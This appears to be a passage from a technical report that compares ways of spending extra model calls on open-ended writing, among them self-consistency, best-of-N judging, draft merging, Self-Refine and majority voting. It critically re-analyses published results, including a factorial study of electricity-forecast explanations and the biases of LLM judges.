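The judge, Prometheus-2-7B, scores a text from 1 to 5 and is more reliable when it also sees a reference answer. MBR uses the other drafts as references. The gain was largest on writing tasks and levelled off at about 20 drafts. But with 30 drafts, MBR takes 870 judge calls, compared with 30 for scoring each draft alone. The comparison doesn't show how well scoring drafts alone would do with as many calls as MBR.

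More recently, Choi and Li (2026) tried to avoid using a judge in *ModeX* by measuring how many words, word pairs and word triples two drafts share. Their program repeatedly splits the drafts into two groups and keeps the larger, until the remaining drafts no longer divide cleanly. It then returns the draft that has most in common with the others in its group. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with a human summary, on news articles from CNN/DailyMail.

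| Method | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One draft | 33.0 | 34.0 |
| ModeX, 4 drafts | 33.4 | 35.0 |
| ModeX, 16 drafts | 34.3 | 35.8 |
| LLM judge choosing from 16 | 32.7 | 34.5 |
| Reward model choosing from 16 | 33.5 | 35.7 |
| Self-Refine, four revisions | 29.8 | 24.0 |

ModeX's gains are small but larger than the standard deviation between single drafts, which is 0.4 to 0.5 points. ROUGE measures shared words, so it may overrate a method that also selects drafts by shared words, and it doesn't check facts. In Choi and Li's own example of a good choice, the selected summary contradicts itself by dating the start of life to about 3.8 billion years ago and its evolution into complex forms to 4 billion years ago.

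### Asking the model which draft is most consistent

In universal self-consistency, the model compares the drafts itself. A program numbers the drafts and puts them all into one prompt, which instructs the model to reply with the number of the draft most consistent with the rest. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, using eight drafts from PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5.

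On GovReport, where the model summarises government documents of about 7,900 words, PaLM 2-L's ROUGE-1 score rose from 38.8 with greedy decoding to 40.2. On summaries of television episodes, it rose from 30.6 to 31.7, but another measure, BERTScore, fell slightly. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 62.1% to 67.7% for PaLM 2-L and from 79.8% to 82.5% for GPT-3.5.

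Asking for the most detailed summary worked better than asking for the most consistent one, raising the GovReport score to 42.4 and the television score to 33.0. Part of the gain may come from length, since a longer summary has more chances to match the reference. Still, the result suggests that consistency was a convenient proxy for quality, and that a developer who knows what makes a good summary should ask for that instead.

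The model has to consider all the drafts at once, which becomes harder as their number grows. The television summaries stopped improving after five drafts, and accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of drafts rose from 8 to 16. Shuffling eight drafts hardly changed the results, but *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) found that with a longer list the model usually picked the first draft.

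### When the drafts are nearly the same

Choosing among drafts can't help much if they all say the same thing. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) tested this with three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and up to 64 drafts per prompt. Their program converted each draft into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), grouped similar drafts and returned the most central one in the largest group. On mathematics, where the program grouped final answers, this raised accuracy by 10 to 29 points. On 120 open-ended prompts, it raised scores by at most 0.30 points on a judge's ten-point scale.

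The drafts from the main model, Qwen2.5-3B, hardly differed, and the largest group typically held 97% of them. All 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" opened the same way and varied only in which factors they listed. The version without instruction training produced much more varied drafts, with 38% in the largest group, but its answers were worse.

Raising the temperature to get more varied drafts lowered their quality by more than selection could recover. The average draft scored 0.81 points lower at a temperature of 1.5 than at 1.0, and selection recovered only 0.17 points.

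Universal self-consistency did no better overall. It gained 0.33 points with eight drafts of Qwen2.5-3B but showed no measurable gain with 64. Ahmed and Elafifi conclude that the drafts are the limit, not the method of choosing among them. They are probably right, but an embedding can miss differences that matter to a reader, and they didn't try a strong outside judge as the selector. Embeddings were also the weakest similarity measure in the experiment by Wu, Fernandes and colleagues. Large current models may produce more varied drafts, but the only evidence on size here is a 20-prompt check of a 7-billion-parameter model, whose drafts were just as alike.

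### Choosing with a judge or reward model

In best-of-N selection, a judge or reward model (a model trained, usually on human preferences, to score text) scores each of N drafts, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. A judge can choose a good but unusual draft if it scores the draft accurately. Mirzaei found that small models choosing among their own mathematics solutions did worse than a majority vote, but a majority vote is not possible with prose.

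Creative writing is hard to judge reliably. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained a judge to compare pairs of texts, and it picked the better one 57.5% of the time on cultural and creative writing, compared with 50% for guessing. Taking a majority of eight verdicts raised this only to 59.2%. Specialised training may help more. *StoryAlign* (2026) had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and used reward models to choose among them. In head-to-head comparisons, its own 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the inferior story less than 30% of the time. These comparisons were between selectors, so they don't show how much better the chosen story was than a single draft, or whether the gain justified generating 15 more stories.

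Automatic metrics have long been used to choose between translations, but they don't reliably distinguish good translations from better ones. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, collected eight translations from different systems for each of about 200 texts and measured how often a selection method chose the one that human raters had scored highest. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and the standard metrics mostly succeeded 11 to 18% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing every pair in both orders and counting wins, succeeded 20% of the time from English into Chinese and 36% into Russian.

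Judging both orders matters because a judge may favour whichever text comes first. On the Chinese translations, swapping the order changed the verdict on 13.5% of pairs for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 51.4% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting the judge reason before its verdict made little difference.

For the competition itself, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote eight versions of every translation, and Gemini made 142 comparisons to choose among the 16. A full tournament would have taken 240. The tests show that these comparisons rank translations better than the metrics do, but not whether the same tokens would have produced a better translation if used differently, for instance on a single attempt by a model with a longer reasoning budget.

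### Voting on facts and segments

Long answers usually contain several facts, and a program can count how often each fact appears across drafts even when it can't do the same for whole answers. In Thirukovalluru and colleagues' method, a program splits each draft into sentences, groups sentences that mean the same thing, and discards groups below a minimum size. The model then writes an answer from the longest sentence in each remaining group.

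Suppose that, of five drafts about a museum, four give its opening year as 1902, three mention a fire and one mentions free entry on Sundays. If a fact must appear in at least two drafts, the final answer will include the opening year and the fire but omit the free entry, even if it is true. MBR also risks losing true but rare facts, but the loss here is smaller because one unusual sentence no longer causes a draft's other facts to be discarded.

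With 50 drafts from ChatGPT, the method raised the share of expected short answers found in the response from 37.1% to 44.1% on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. Picking the single most consistent draft gave 39.1%. On ELI5, a set of explanatory questions from Reddit, coverage of the reference claims rose from 18.7% to 21.4%. But more complete answers score higher on both measures, and the merged answers were much longer, at 101 words instead of 56 on ASQA and 164 instead of 104 on ELI5. A single draft prompted for a more complete answer of that length would have been a useful control, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

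Voting on segments can also improve precision, the share of stated facts that are true. *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, presented at NeurIPS, uses an algorithm for aligning genetic sequences to separate the passages that drafts share from those where they differ. A further step builds the final response. This method improved the factual precision of biographies. Another approach, fine-grained self-consistency, has a model regenerate the text from segments on which the drafts agree. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) notes that these extra rounds of generation make the user wait longer.

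### Merging the drafts

In draft synthesis, a model reads the original prompt and every draft, compares the drafts, and writes a final version. Because this version is new text, it can be better than any of the drafts, but it can also introduce new errors. The user also has to wait for a second full-length output after the slowest draft has finished.

*Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, D'souza and colleagues, 2025) compared merging with best-of-N selection on the same five drafts. Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters, merged the drafts, with instructions to use the best parts and leave out the worst. A reward model selected a single draft. GPT-4o compared the results with answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro on difficult open-ended prompts. When Command A had also written the drafts, merging beat selection in 9 of 11 languages. In translation, the merged text scored higher than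 the best of the five drafts in German, Russian and Chinese, but by less than one point on an automatic metric.

Giving both methods the same budget would probably not reverse the result on open-ended prompts. At the prices in the table, five drafts and a merge cost 11,500 units, enough for seven drafts without a merge. Khairi and colleagues found that both methods levelled off after about seven drafts and that merging stayed ahead.

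Their results for Aya Expanse, a model with 8 billion parameters, are harder to interpret. Command A, which is about 14 times larger, merged those drafts too and so wrote the final text. Some of the improvement might have appeared if Command A had answered the question directly.

Merging depends on having drafts with different strengths. In a test on 1,000 prompts with drafts from five models, merging had a win rate of 65.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 61.0% for selecting one draft. With five drafts from DeepSeek-V3 alone, the figures were 59.0% and 58.9%. On geography questions, merging answers from five models gave 58.6% accuracy, compared with 48.9% for the best of the five and 40.5% for Command A, which did the merging. This result is good evidence that merging can combine knowledge from several models, but it is less informative about merging drafts from one model.

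The merging model also has to be large. Smaller models were better at scoring drafts than at merging them, and replacing a 27-billion-parameter merging model with Command A raised the win rate by 5.5 points.

*Compute as Teacher* (2025) also found that synthesis beat selection on HealthBench, a set of health questions with long answers. On about 1% of questions with a checkable answer, synthesis was right even though every draft was wrong, so no selection method could have succeeded. However, *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites a finding that merged outputs often just copy one of the drafts. When that happens, the user pays for a full-length output when the number of the copied draft would have been enough.

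### Revising one draft

Self-Refine uses its extra calls to criticise and rewrite a single draft. Madaan and colleagues reported their largest gains on open-ended tasks. With GPT-4, the score rose from 25.4% to 74.6% for dialogue replies, from 30.4% to 56.0% for inventing acronyms, and from 3.8% to 36.2% for rewriting a review with the opposite sentiment.

These are preference scores, which makes the gains seem larger than they are. The two dialogue figures add up to 100% because they come from one comparison, in which the refined reply won about three times in four. The figures for the rewritten reviews add up to only 40%, so presumably the other 60% of comparisons had no winner. People rated a subset of the outputs without knowing which method had produced them, and GPT-4 also served as a judge. The headline figures appear to come from GPT-4's ratings, which means it was rating its own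 writing.

Madaan and colleagues checked whether several plain drafts would do as well as Self-Refine. People preferred ChatGPT's refined output to all four of its plain drafts. But four rounds of Self-Refine can take nine calls, so four drafts cost much less. For acronyms, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6% on the first draft, 48.0% after rewriting without criticism and 56.4% with full Self-Refine, so nearly half the gain came from rewriting alone.

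Newer results are mixed. In Choi and Li's experiment, Self-Refine made news summaries worse than a single draft, by 3 points for Qwen and 10 for Llama. *R2-Write* (2026) found that longer reasoning helps current reasoning models much less in open-ended writing than in mathematics, and attributes this to a lack of effective reflection and revision.

Translation gives the best direct comparison between revising and drawing independent drafts. *Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) gave both approaches the same number of rounds, up to 30, using two Qwen3 models and GPT-4o-mini. The revision prompt was just "Please translate again for a better version." The second version was clearly better than the first, but after about five rounds quality stopped improving and sometimes fell. Quality improved further when an automatic metric chose the best version. With few rounds, choosing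 among revisions worked better than choosing among independent drafts.

Human raters compared the two methods at 30 rounds, with each method's final translation selected by the metric. They found Qwen3-32B's revised translations more fluent and better in style, but its independent ones more accurate. Revision probably loses accuracy because the source text has less influence as earlier translations fill the prompt. Showing the model only its latest version improved the results and reduces the input cost. The model still has to read at least one earlier translation for each revision, so the two methods' budgets differ even when the number of rounds is the same. The loss of accuracy would probably matter more than the gain in style for a legal contract, but it might matter less for an advertisement.

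## A factorial experiment on written explanations

Most tests on prose so far compared one or two strategies at a time, on different tasks and with different judges. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested a plain prompt, CoT, Reflexion and a form of self-consistency on the same writing task and recorded the cost of each. They concluded that the plain prompt was nearly as good as the most expensive strategy, and that CoT made the writing worse. The scores support the first conclusion, although a direct ranking favoured the expensive strategy more clearly than the scores did. The second conclusion depends on which generators are included in each average.

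### The design

A factorial experiment varies several things at once and tests their combinations. For example, two generators and two strategies make four combinations. Every result counts towards both the comparison between generators and the comparison between strategies. Comparing all four combinations also shows whether a strategy that helps one generator harms the other, which an experiment with a single generator can't show.

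The texts were explanations of electricity forecasts for one house near Paris. Four forecasting programs predicted a week's consumption, mostly from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and public holidays. For three of the programs, one of two attribution methods (SHAP or LIME) could estimate how much each input raised or lowered the forecast. The generator turned these numbers into prose. If the attribution for last week's consumption was +12.34 kWh, the generator might write that high recent use raised the forecast by about 12 kWh. The prompt specified an explanation of at most six bullet points and 200 words that a lay reader could use to understand the forecast and decide how much to trust it.

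Three of the four programs appeared with SHAP attributions, with LIME attributions and with none, while the fourth appeared only with none, making ten combinations. Using three different weeks for each combination gave 30 inputs to explain. GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B explained each input using eight strategies. DeepSeek-R1 used only six, because it already reasons by default and Lukassen and colleagues therefore left out the two CoT strategies. The resulting 22 pairs of generator and strategy, each applied to all 30 inputs, produced 660 explanations.

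### How the strategies worked

Zero-shot CoT added the instruction "Think step-by-step" to the plain prompt. The 200-word limit still applied to the whole response, so the model had almost no room to reason before the explanation.

Lukassen and colleagues' self-consistency strategy is what this report calls draft synthesis. The generator wrote seven drafts at temperature 1.0 and then merged them at 0.2. The merging instructions were to select the most insightful sentences from each draft and resolve contradictions. No step counted how many drafts made the same claim, so a claim that appeared in only one draft could still reach the final text.

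Reflexion allowed up to six trials. GPT-4o graded each draft from 1 to 5 on its accuracy, its coverage of the main factors, its clarity, and how well it conveyed confidence in the forecast. The loop ended early if all four grades were at least 4. Otherwise the generator wrote itself one sentence of advice and tried again, with up to three of these notes in memory. The grader saw the same forecast and any attributions that the generator had seen, so it could catch a misquoted number, but it had nothing comparable to the result of running a program. When GPT-4o was the generator, it graded its own drafts.

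The other four strategies were few-shot prompting with four worked examples, few-shot CoT, a prompt that gave the model the role of a data scientist and teacher, and meta-prompting, here a six-step reasoning template.

### Scores and costs

Two LLM judges, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored every explanation from 1 to 5 on four criteria: accuracy, relevance to a lay reader, relevance to an expert, and helpfulness for judging how accurate the forecast was. They used a method called G-Eval, in which the judge works through a list of checks before scoring. The method then weights each possible score by the probability the judge gives it:

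score = Σ *i* × P(*i*), for *i* from 1 to 5

A judge that gives a 70% probability to a rating of 4 and 30% to a rating of 5 therefore produces a score of 4.3. The next table shows the average score over both judges and all four criteria.

| Strategy | Score | Tokens | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft synthesis ("self-consistency") | 4.44 | 3,718 | 219 |
| Zero-shot | 4.35 | 499 | 23 |
| Reflexion | 4.35 | 2,184 | 133 |
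| Role-based | 4.32 | 539 | 25 |
| Few-shot | 4.25 | 520 | 30 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 4.17 | 280 | 29 |
| Meta-prompting | 4.01 | 525 | 29 |
| Few-shot CoT | 4.01 | 215 | 35 |

Draft synthesis scored 0.09 points higher than the plain prompt and used over seven times as many tokens. The paper's discussion section gives the scores as 4.21 and 4.12, which have the same gap but don't match the results table. *Quality Without Usefulness*, a follow-up by the same group (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), gives them as 4.50 and 4.36. One possible cause of these discrepancies is a fifth criterion, which the first paper mentions in places but doesn't report.

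The token column seems to count only output, since few-shot CoT has the lowest figure even though its prompt included four worked examples. Draft synthesis looks somewhat more expensive when input is also counted, because the merging call takes all seven drafts as input. It costs about nine times as much as the plain prompt, assuming a 500-token prompt billed for every call, texts of 280 tokens and the prices from the worked example in the first section.

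The times are less informative. Llama ran on a local machine and averaged 151 seconds per explanation across all strategies, while GPT-4o ran through a commercial service and averaged 12. Draft synthesis also took a little longer than eight plain calls made one after another, so the drafts probably didn't run in parallel.

Reflexion used more than four times as many tokens as the plain prompt for the same score. Its grader's criteria closely resembled those of the final judges, an advantage the other strategies lacked. But the plain prompt already scored 4.70 for accuracy, which left little to correct on that criterion.

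### How much depended on the generator

Lukassen and colleagues measured the size of each effect with omega-squared (ω²), an estimate of the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for. It is near 0 if the factor makes no difference and 1 if it explains everything. When an experiment compares *k* groups with N texts in total, the formula is

ω² = (*k* − 1)(F − 1) / [(*k* − 1)(F − 1) + N]

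where F is the variation between the groups' averages relative to the variation within groups. F is about 1 when the groups differ only by chance. For the three generators on expert relevance, F was 332.15, so ω² = 662.3 / 1,322.3 = 0.50.

The generator's ω² was 0.20 for accuracy, 0.25 for lay relevance, 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.50 for expert relevance. The strategy's ω² ranged from 0.04 to 0.14. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and Llama 3.90. The best and worst generators therefore differed by 0.76 points, compared with 0.43 for the best and worst strategies.

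A strategy's effect also depended on the generator, with a reported ω² of 0.28 to 0.41 for the interaction. If a strategy adds 0.3 points for one model and takes 0.3 from another, its average effect is zero, which doesn't help anyone choose a prompt for either model.

Those figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Judging by the published F values, they seem to be shares of the variation left after removing the average effects of generator and strategy. By a rough calculation, the interaction accounts for 15 to 20% of all the variation. That is still more than the choice of strategy explains on its own, and it supports the paper's conclusion that no single strategy is best for every generator. But the table of strategies averages over generators, so a developer can't use it to find the best strategy for a particular generator.

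### Did chain-of-thought make the explanations worse?

The claim that CoT hurts rests mainly on its low scores, 4.17 without examples and 4.01 with them, compared with 4.35 for the plain prompt. But unlike the CoT averages, the plain prompt's average includes DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring generator.

The published average score was 4.29 across the six strategies that all three generators used. R1 averaged 4.66, so GPT-4o and Llama together averaged 4.10. With zero-shot CoT, those two averaged 4.17, slightly above their average for the other strategies.

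Comparing the generators on the plain prompt alone requires a guess at R1's zero-shot score. If that score equals R1's overall average on each criterion, the other two generators must have scored the values in the third column of the next table with the plain prompt. These values are only illustrative, because they depend on that assumption and were not measured.

| Criterion | Zero-shot, all three generators | Zero-shot without R1 (illustration) | Zero-shot CoT (never run on R1) |
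| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 4.70 | 4.70 | 4.71 |
| Lay relevance | 4.36 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| Expert relevance | 4.00 | 3.78 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.36 | 4.15 | 4.12 |
| Average | 4.35 | 4.20 | 4.17 |

The gap shrinks from 0.18 points to 0.03, and most of what remains is on expert relevance, although the prompt asked for text aimed at lay readers. This result depends on the zero-shot score assumed for R1. The two strategies would be level if that score were 4.74, while the full 0.18-point gap would remain if it were only 4.36. R1's actual zero-shot score could differ noticeably from its average because strategy and generator interact so strongly.

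Leaving R1 out of the CoT results distorts the costs too. In the table of costs, CoT appears to use little more than half as many tokens as the plain prompt, although asking for extra reasoning should increase the number. Over the six shared strategies, R1 wrote about three times as many tokens as the other two generators, presumably because of its hidden reasoning. If that ratio also held for the plain prompt, GPT-4o and Llama wrote about 300 tokens per response, roughly the same as with CoT. The average CoT response was 280 tokens, or about 210 words, so most of it must have been the explanation itself. The experiment therefore tested the instruction to think step by step, but hardly tested written reasoning. The time column is distorted in the opposite direction and makes CoT look slower, because slow local runs of Llama make up half of the CoT results and only a third of the others.

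Lukassen and colleagues also had the judges rank the strategies directly, using 60 sets of explanations. Each set contained one explanation from each of the eight strategies for the same input. R1 had no CoT explanations, so the sets can only have come from GPT-4o and Llama, which makes the rankings a fairer test of CoT than the scores. The judges produced 119 usable rankings.

| Strategy | Average rank | Times ranked best | Times ranked worst |
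| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft synthesis | 2.86 | 37 | 2 |
| Reflexion | 3.41 | 19 | 2 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 3.71 | 16 | 1 |
| Zero-shot | 3.92 | 16 | 6 |
| Role-based | 4.14 | 14 | 6 |
| Few-shot | 5.86 | 6 | 22 |
| Few-shot CoT | 6.02 | 5 | 35 |
| Meta-prompting | 6.07 | 6 | 45 |

Zero-shot CoT came third, 0.21 places ahead of the plain prompt, although its score had put it sixth. A difference that small could be chance, so it doesn't show that CoT helped. Draft synthesis finished about one place ahead of the plain prompt, which is harder to attribute to chance. It probably produces somewhat better text from these two generators, but ranks don't measure how much better. The experiment also doesn't show whether using 3,718 tokens another way would have done as well.

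The paper's tests of individual pairs support the same conclusion. After correction for the number of comparisons, the paper lists no significant difference between draft synthesis and the plain prompt, or between the plain prompt and zero-shot CoT. The only significant difference it lists for zero-shot CoT is an accuracy score 0.58 points higher than that of few-shot CoT. Those two strategies used the same generators and the same instruction to reason, so the worked examples must account for the difference. Few-shot prompting without CoT also scored lower on accuracy than the plain prompt (4.33 against 4.70). The examples described forecasts in other fields, such as supermarket sales in Madrid, and the generators may have copied something unsuitable from them. But few-shot prompting scored highest for helpfulness, perhaps because at least one example compared the forecast with the program's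 usual error.

Two strategies may differ even where the tests found no significant difference. The tests treated the scores as separate groups, although the scores for every strategy came from the same 30 inputs. Comparing scores input by input would remove the variation between easy and hard inputs and could detect smaller differences.

Lukassen and colleagues ran two checks that could answer the objection about R1. In one, they fitted statistical models that controlled for the generator, and strategy still had a significant effect on all four criteria. This shows that some strategies differ from others, but the poor results for meta-prompting and few-shot CoT could be enough to produce that effect. The statistical models don't test zero-shot CoT against the plain prompt. They also assume that R1's advantage is the same with every strategy, which the interaction contradicts.

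The other check compared the order of the ranking with the order of the scores. The two correlated strongly (−0.857, where −1 would be perfect because a low rank is good), and the authors take this as support for the scoring method. But the correlation covers the whole list, and the two methods disagree on some strategies, including zero-shot CoT. The agreement between the two judges is also weaker than the Kendall's W of 0.72 suggests, because judges who ranked at random would average 0.5. A W of 0.72 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.44 between their rankings.

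This experiment gives little reason to think that zero-shot CoT harms written explanations, and no reliable evidence that it improves them. That fits the earlier finding that CoT adds little to tasks without a chain of dependent steps.

### Biases of LLM judges

All of these results come from LLM judges, which can prefer a text for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as the order of presentation. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had open-weight models from four families compare pairs of answers in both orders, and the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of the pairs. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 tend to prefer later options. R1 was one of the two judges in the ranking, so the ranking is reliable only if the judges saw the eight explanations in shuffled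 order. The paper that reports the ranking doesn't specify whether they did.

Direct comparison can also reveal differences that don't show up in scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so many pairs tied. When GPT-5 directly compared the answers in 3,662 tied pairs where one was better, it almost always picked a winner, and 78.5% of its picks were right. But a judge that has to choose may also pick a winner when there is hardly any difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini picked winners between answers whose average scores differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10, and that the verdicts often flipped when the comparison was repeated. Zero-shot CoT's rise from sixth to third could therefore reflect a difference that didn't show up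 in its scores, or just noise. R1's absence from the ranking would also be enough to explain the rise.

Judges also respond to surface features. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests seven biases, including preferences for longer answers, positive wording, professional formatting, and claims backed by invented citations. The limits of 200 words and six bullet points reduce the effect of length and some formatting. Wang and colleagues found that phrases that merely imitate reasoning, such as "wait, let me think", also changed a judge's verdict, and the limits wouldn't prevent that. Letting the judge reason seems to help. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that a thinking mode made judges more robust to every bias it tested, although the results for R1 show that reasoning doesn't remove the biases.

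The judges' preference for their own writing matters most for the comparison of generators. It is hard to measure because a model that scores its own text highly may be right. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared the judges' scores with human ratings of the same 5,364 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The self-preference was about 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, or about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

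In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the combined verdict of three other models as the reference. By that standard, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs judged its own answers the winners 4.8 percentage points too often. Rewriting both models' answers in the same style reduced this kind of bias, which suggests that judges partly respond to a familiar way of writing. Similarly, Awuni and colleagues found that judges from all four model families favoured text from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The judges could also predict that text more easily, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

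In the experiment on forecasts, R1 judged its own explanations and GPT-4 judged those of GPT-4o, a model from the same family, while neither judge was related to Llama. Averaging two judges' scores halves the effect of one judge's bias, so if R1 scored its own explanations 0.2 points too high, their average would be 0.1 too high. To account for R1's lead of 0.37 points over GPT-4o, that bias would have to be about 0.74 points, or more if GPT-4 also favoured GPT-4o. This is far more than Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured for any judge. R1's explanations were probably better by the judges' criteria, though perhaps by less than the difference in scores.

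Self-preference has less effect on the comparison of strategies, because most of them used the same mix of generators. CoT is again the exception, because any inflation of R1's scores raises the averages of the six strategies R1 used but not the two CoT averages.

### From high scores to useful explanations

The 660 explanations cover only one household and three weeks. Lukassen and colleagues chose weeks in which the four forecasting programs' errors followed a set order, so the weeks may not be typical. Each combination produced one explanation at temperature 1.0, and a second run would have given somewhat different texts. Electricity use is an easy subject to explain, since most readers already know that heating raises it in winter.

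No people rated or used the explanations. LLMs also stood in for readers in the follow-up experiments, which tested whether such explanations help a reader make decisions. Lukassen and colleagues kept the plain prompt, used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as both writers and readers, and collected 2,730 judgments on 60 weeks of forecasts. In one task, the LLM readers estimated how large the forecast's error was. They were right 45.0% of the time when they saw only the data and the attributions, 47.9% when they also saw the explanation, and 45.8% when they instead saw an explanation written for a different week. None of these differences was significant. The readers reported more confidence with the correct explanation than with none, and about as much with the wrong one.

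None of the five tasks showed a significant overall gain in accuracy. In one of them, the researchers made the forecasts unreliable by replacing the recent consumption figures with values that were wrong for the season. Readers without an explanation recognised that the forecasts were unreliable 30% of the time, compared with only 15% for readers with one, because the generator had described the false figures as if they made sense.

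The follow-up tested only explanations written with the plain prompt. These already scored high but didn't help readers, so a gain of 0.09 points on the same scale is weak evidence that seven more calls would give a reader anything useful. Explanations written with a different strategy might still help, but the follow-up didn't test them.

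## How the gain changes with the generator model

A strategy that helps one generator can fail to help another, or even make its output worse, as the forecast explanations showed. Some of this variation is predictable. A strategy cannot add more than the headroom, and a better model leaves less of it. How much of the headroom a strategy recovers depends on which mistakes the model still makes and how much it already reasons unprompted.

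### Voting when almost every answer is right

Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, sampled two Google models up to 20 times per question. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98% of MATH-500 problems correctly with one chain of thought, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Fifteen samples therefore removed four fifths of the errors, but only 2% of the answers were wrong to begin with. Going from one sample to three took about 167 extra calls per additional correct answer, and going from three to 15 took 3,000. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA with 20 samples, which is one more correct answer out of 250 questions.

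On MATH-500, Flash-Lite's accuracy peaked at about 10 samples and fell slightly after 15. Loo concludes that extra samples add noise to problems the model can already solve, but majority voting wouldn't have that effect. If one sample is right 98% of the time, a majority vote over three is right 99.9% of the time, and more samples raise that further.

Loo had a second model read all the chains and name the most consistent answer instead of counting answers. This selection is harder with 20 chains than with five. Universal self-consistency, which works in much the same way, also lost accuracy with more drafts. The decline in Loo could come from the selection step, from problems on which Flash-Lite's most common answer is wrong, or from chance.

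### What reasoning does to wrong answers

Reasoning models make fewer mistakes, so voting has fewer to correct. They may also make different kinds of mistakes. Althoubi tested this with Qwen3, a family of open models that can run with reasoning on or off. Both modes use the same parameters, so differences in size or training can't explain the results.

The experiment used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each run in two modes. It also included two Olmo-3 models that always reason and two Gemma-3 models that don't, to see whether the pattern held in other families. Counting each Qwen3 mode as a separate model, there were eight models, and each answered 1,171 problems eight times, for 74,944 samples in all. The problems came from MATH-500, two sets of competition mathematics (AIME and AMC), and two multiple-choice sets, GPQA-Diamond (four options per question) and MMLU-Pro (ten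 options).

Voting works best when wrong answers scatter. Althoubi measured this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong samples for the same problem, picked at random, give the same answer. If *n* samples are wrong and *nₐ* of them give the answer *a*, the index is

C = Σ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)], summing over the different wrong answers

Suppose three of eight samples give the right answer. If four of the five wrong samples give 40 and the fifth gives 30, the index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6, and 40 wins the vote by four to three. If the wrong answers instead split into groups of two, two and one, the index is 0.2 and the right answer wins by three to two.

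The table shows the average index over all problems with at least two wrong samples.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

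In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on, by a median of 0.13. The multiple-choice figures are higher partly because there are few wrong options. If there are three, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time.

Both models improved with reasoning on all five benchmarks. Althoubi puts most weight on this consistency, which seems right. Only six of the ten differences are clearly above zero on their own. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, ten improvements out of ten would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the two models answered the same problems.

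The comparison also has a selection problem. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong samples on 117 problems with reasoning off, but on only 25 with it on. Those 25 are probably harder, and hard problems may make particular wrong answers more likely. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough of these problems, and the index rose in all nine, by a median of 0.12. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size is uncertain because each MATH-500 figure in this check comes from about 20 problems.

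### Why voting still recovers a similar share

If wrong answers agree more often, voting should help less. At first sight, the MATH-500 results confirm this.

| Model | One sample | Vote over eight | Gain in points | Share of headroom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 94.8% | 96.4% | 1.6 | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 4.4 | 30% |
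| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 95.8% | 97.0% | 1.2 | 29% |

The gains are three to four times as large with reasoning off, but the headroom is larger by a similar factor, so the gains are almost the same as a share of headroom. Across all eight models, the four that reasoned gained an average of 25.0% of their headroom on MATH-500, and the other four gained 24.9%. The averages are this close partly by luck, since the shares for single models range from 17% to 32% and a gain of 1.2 points is only six problems.

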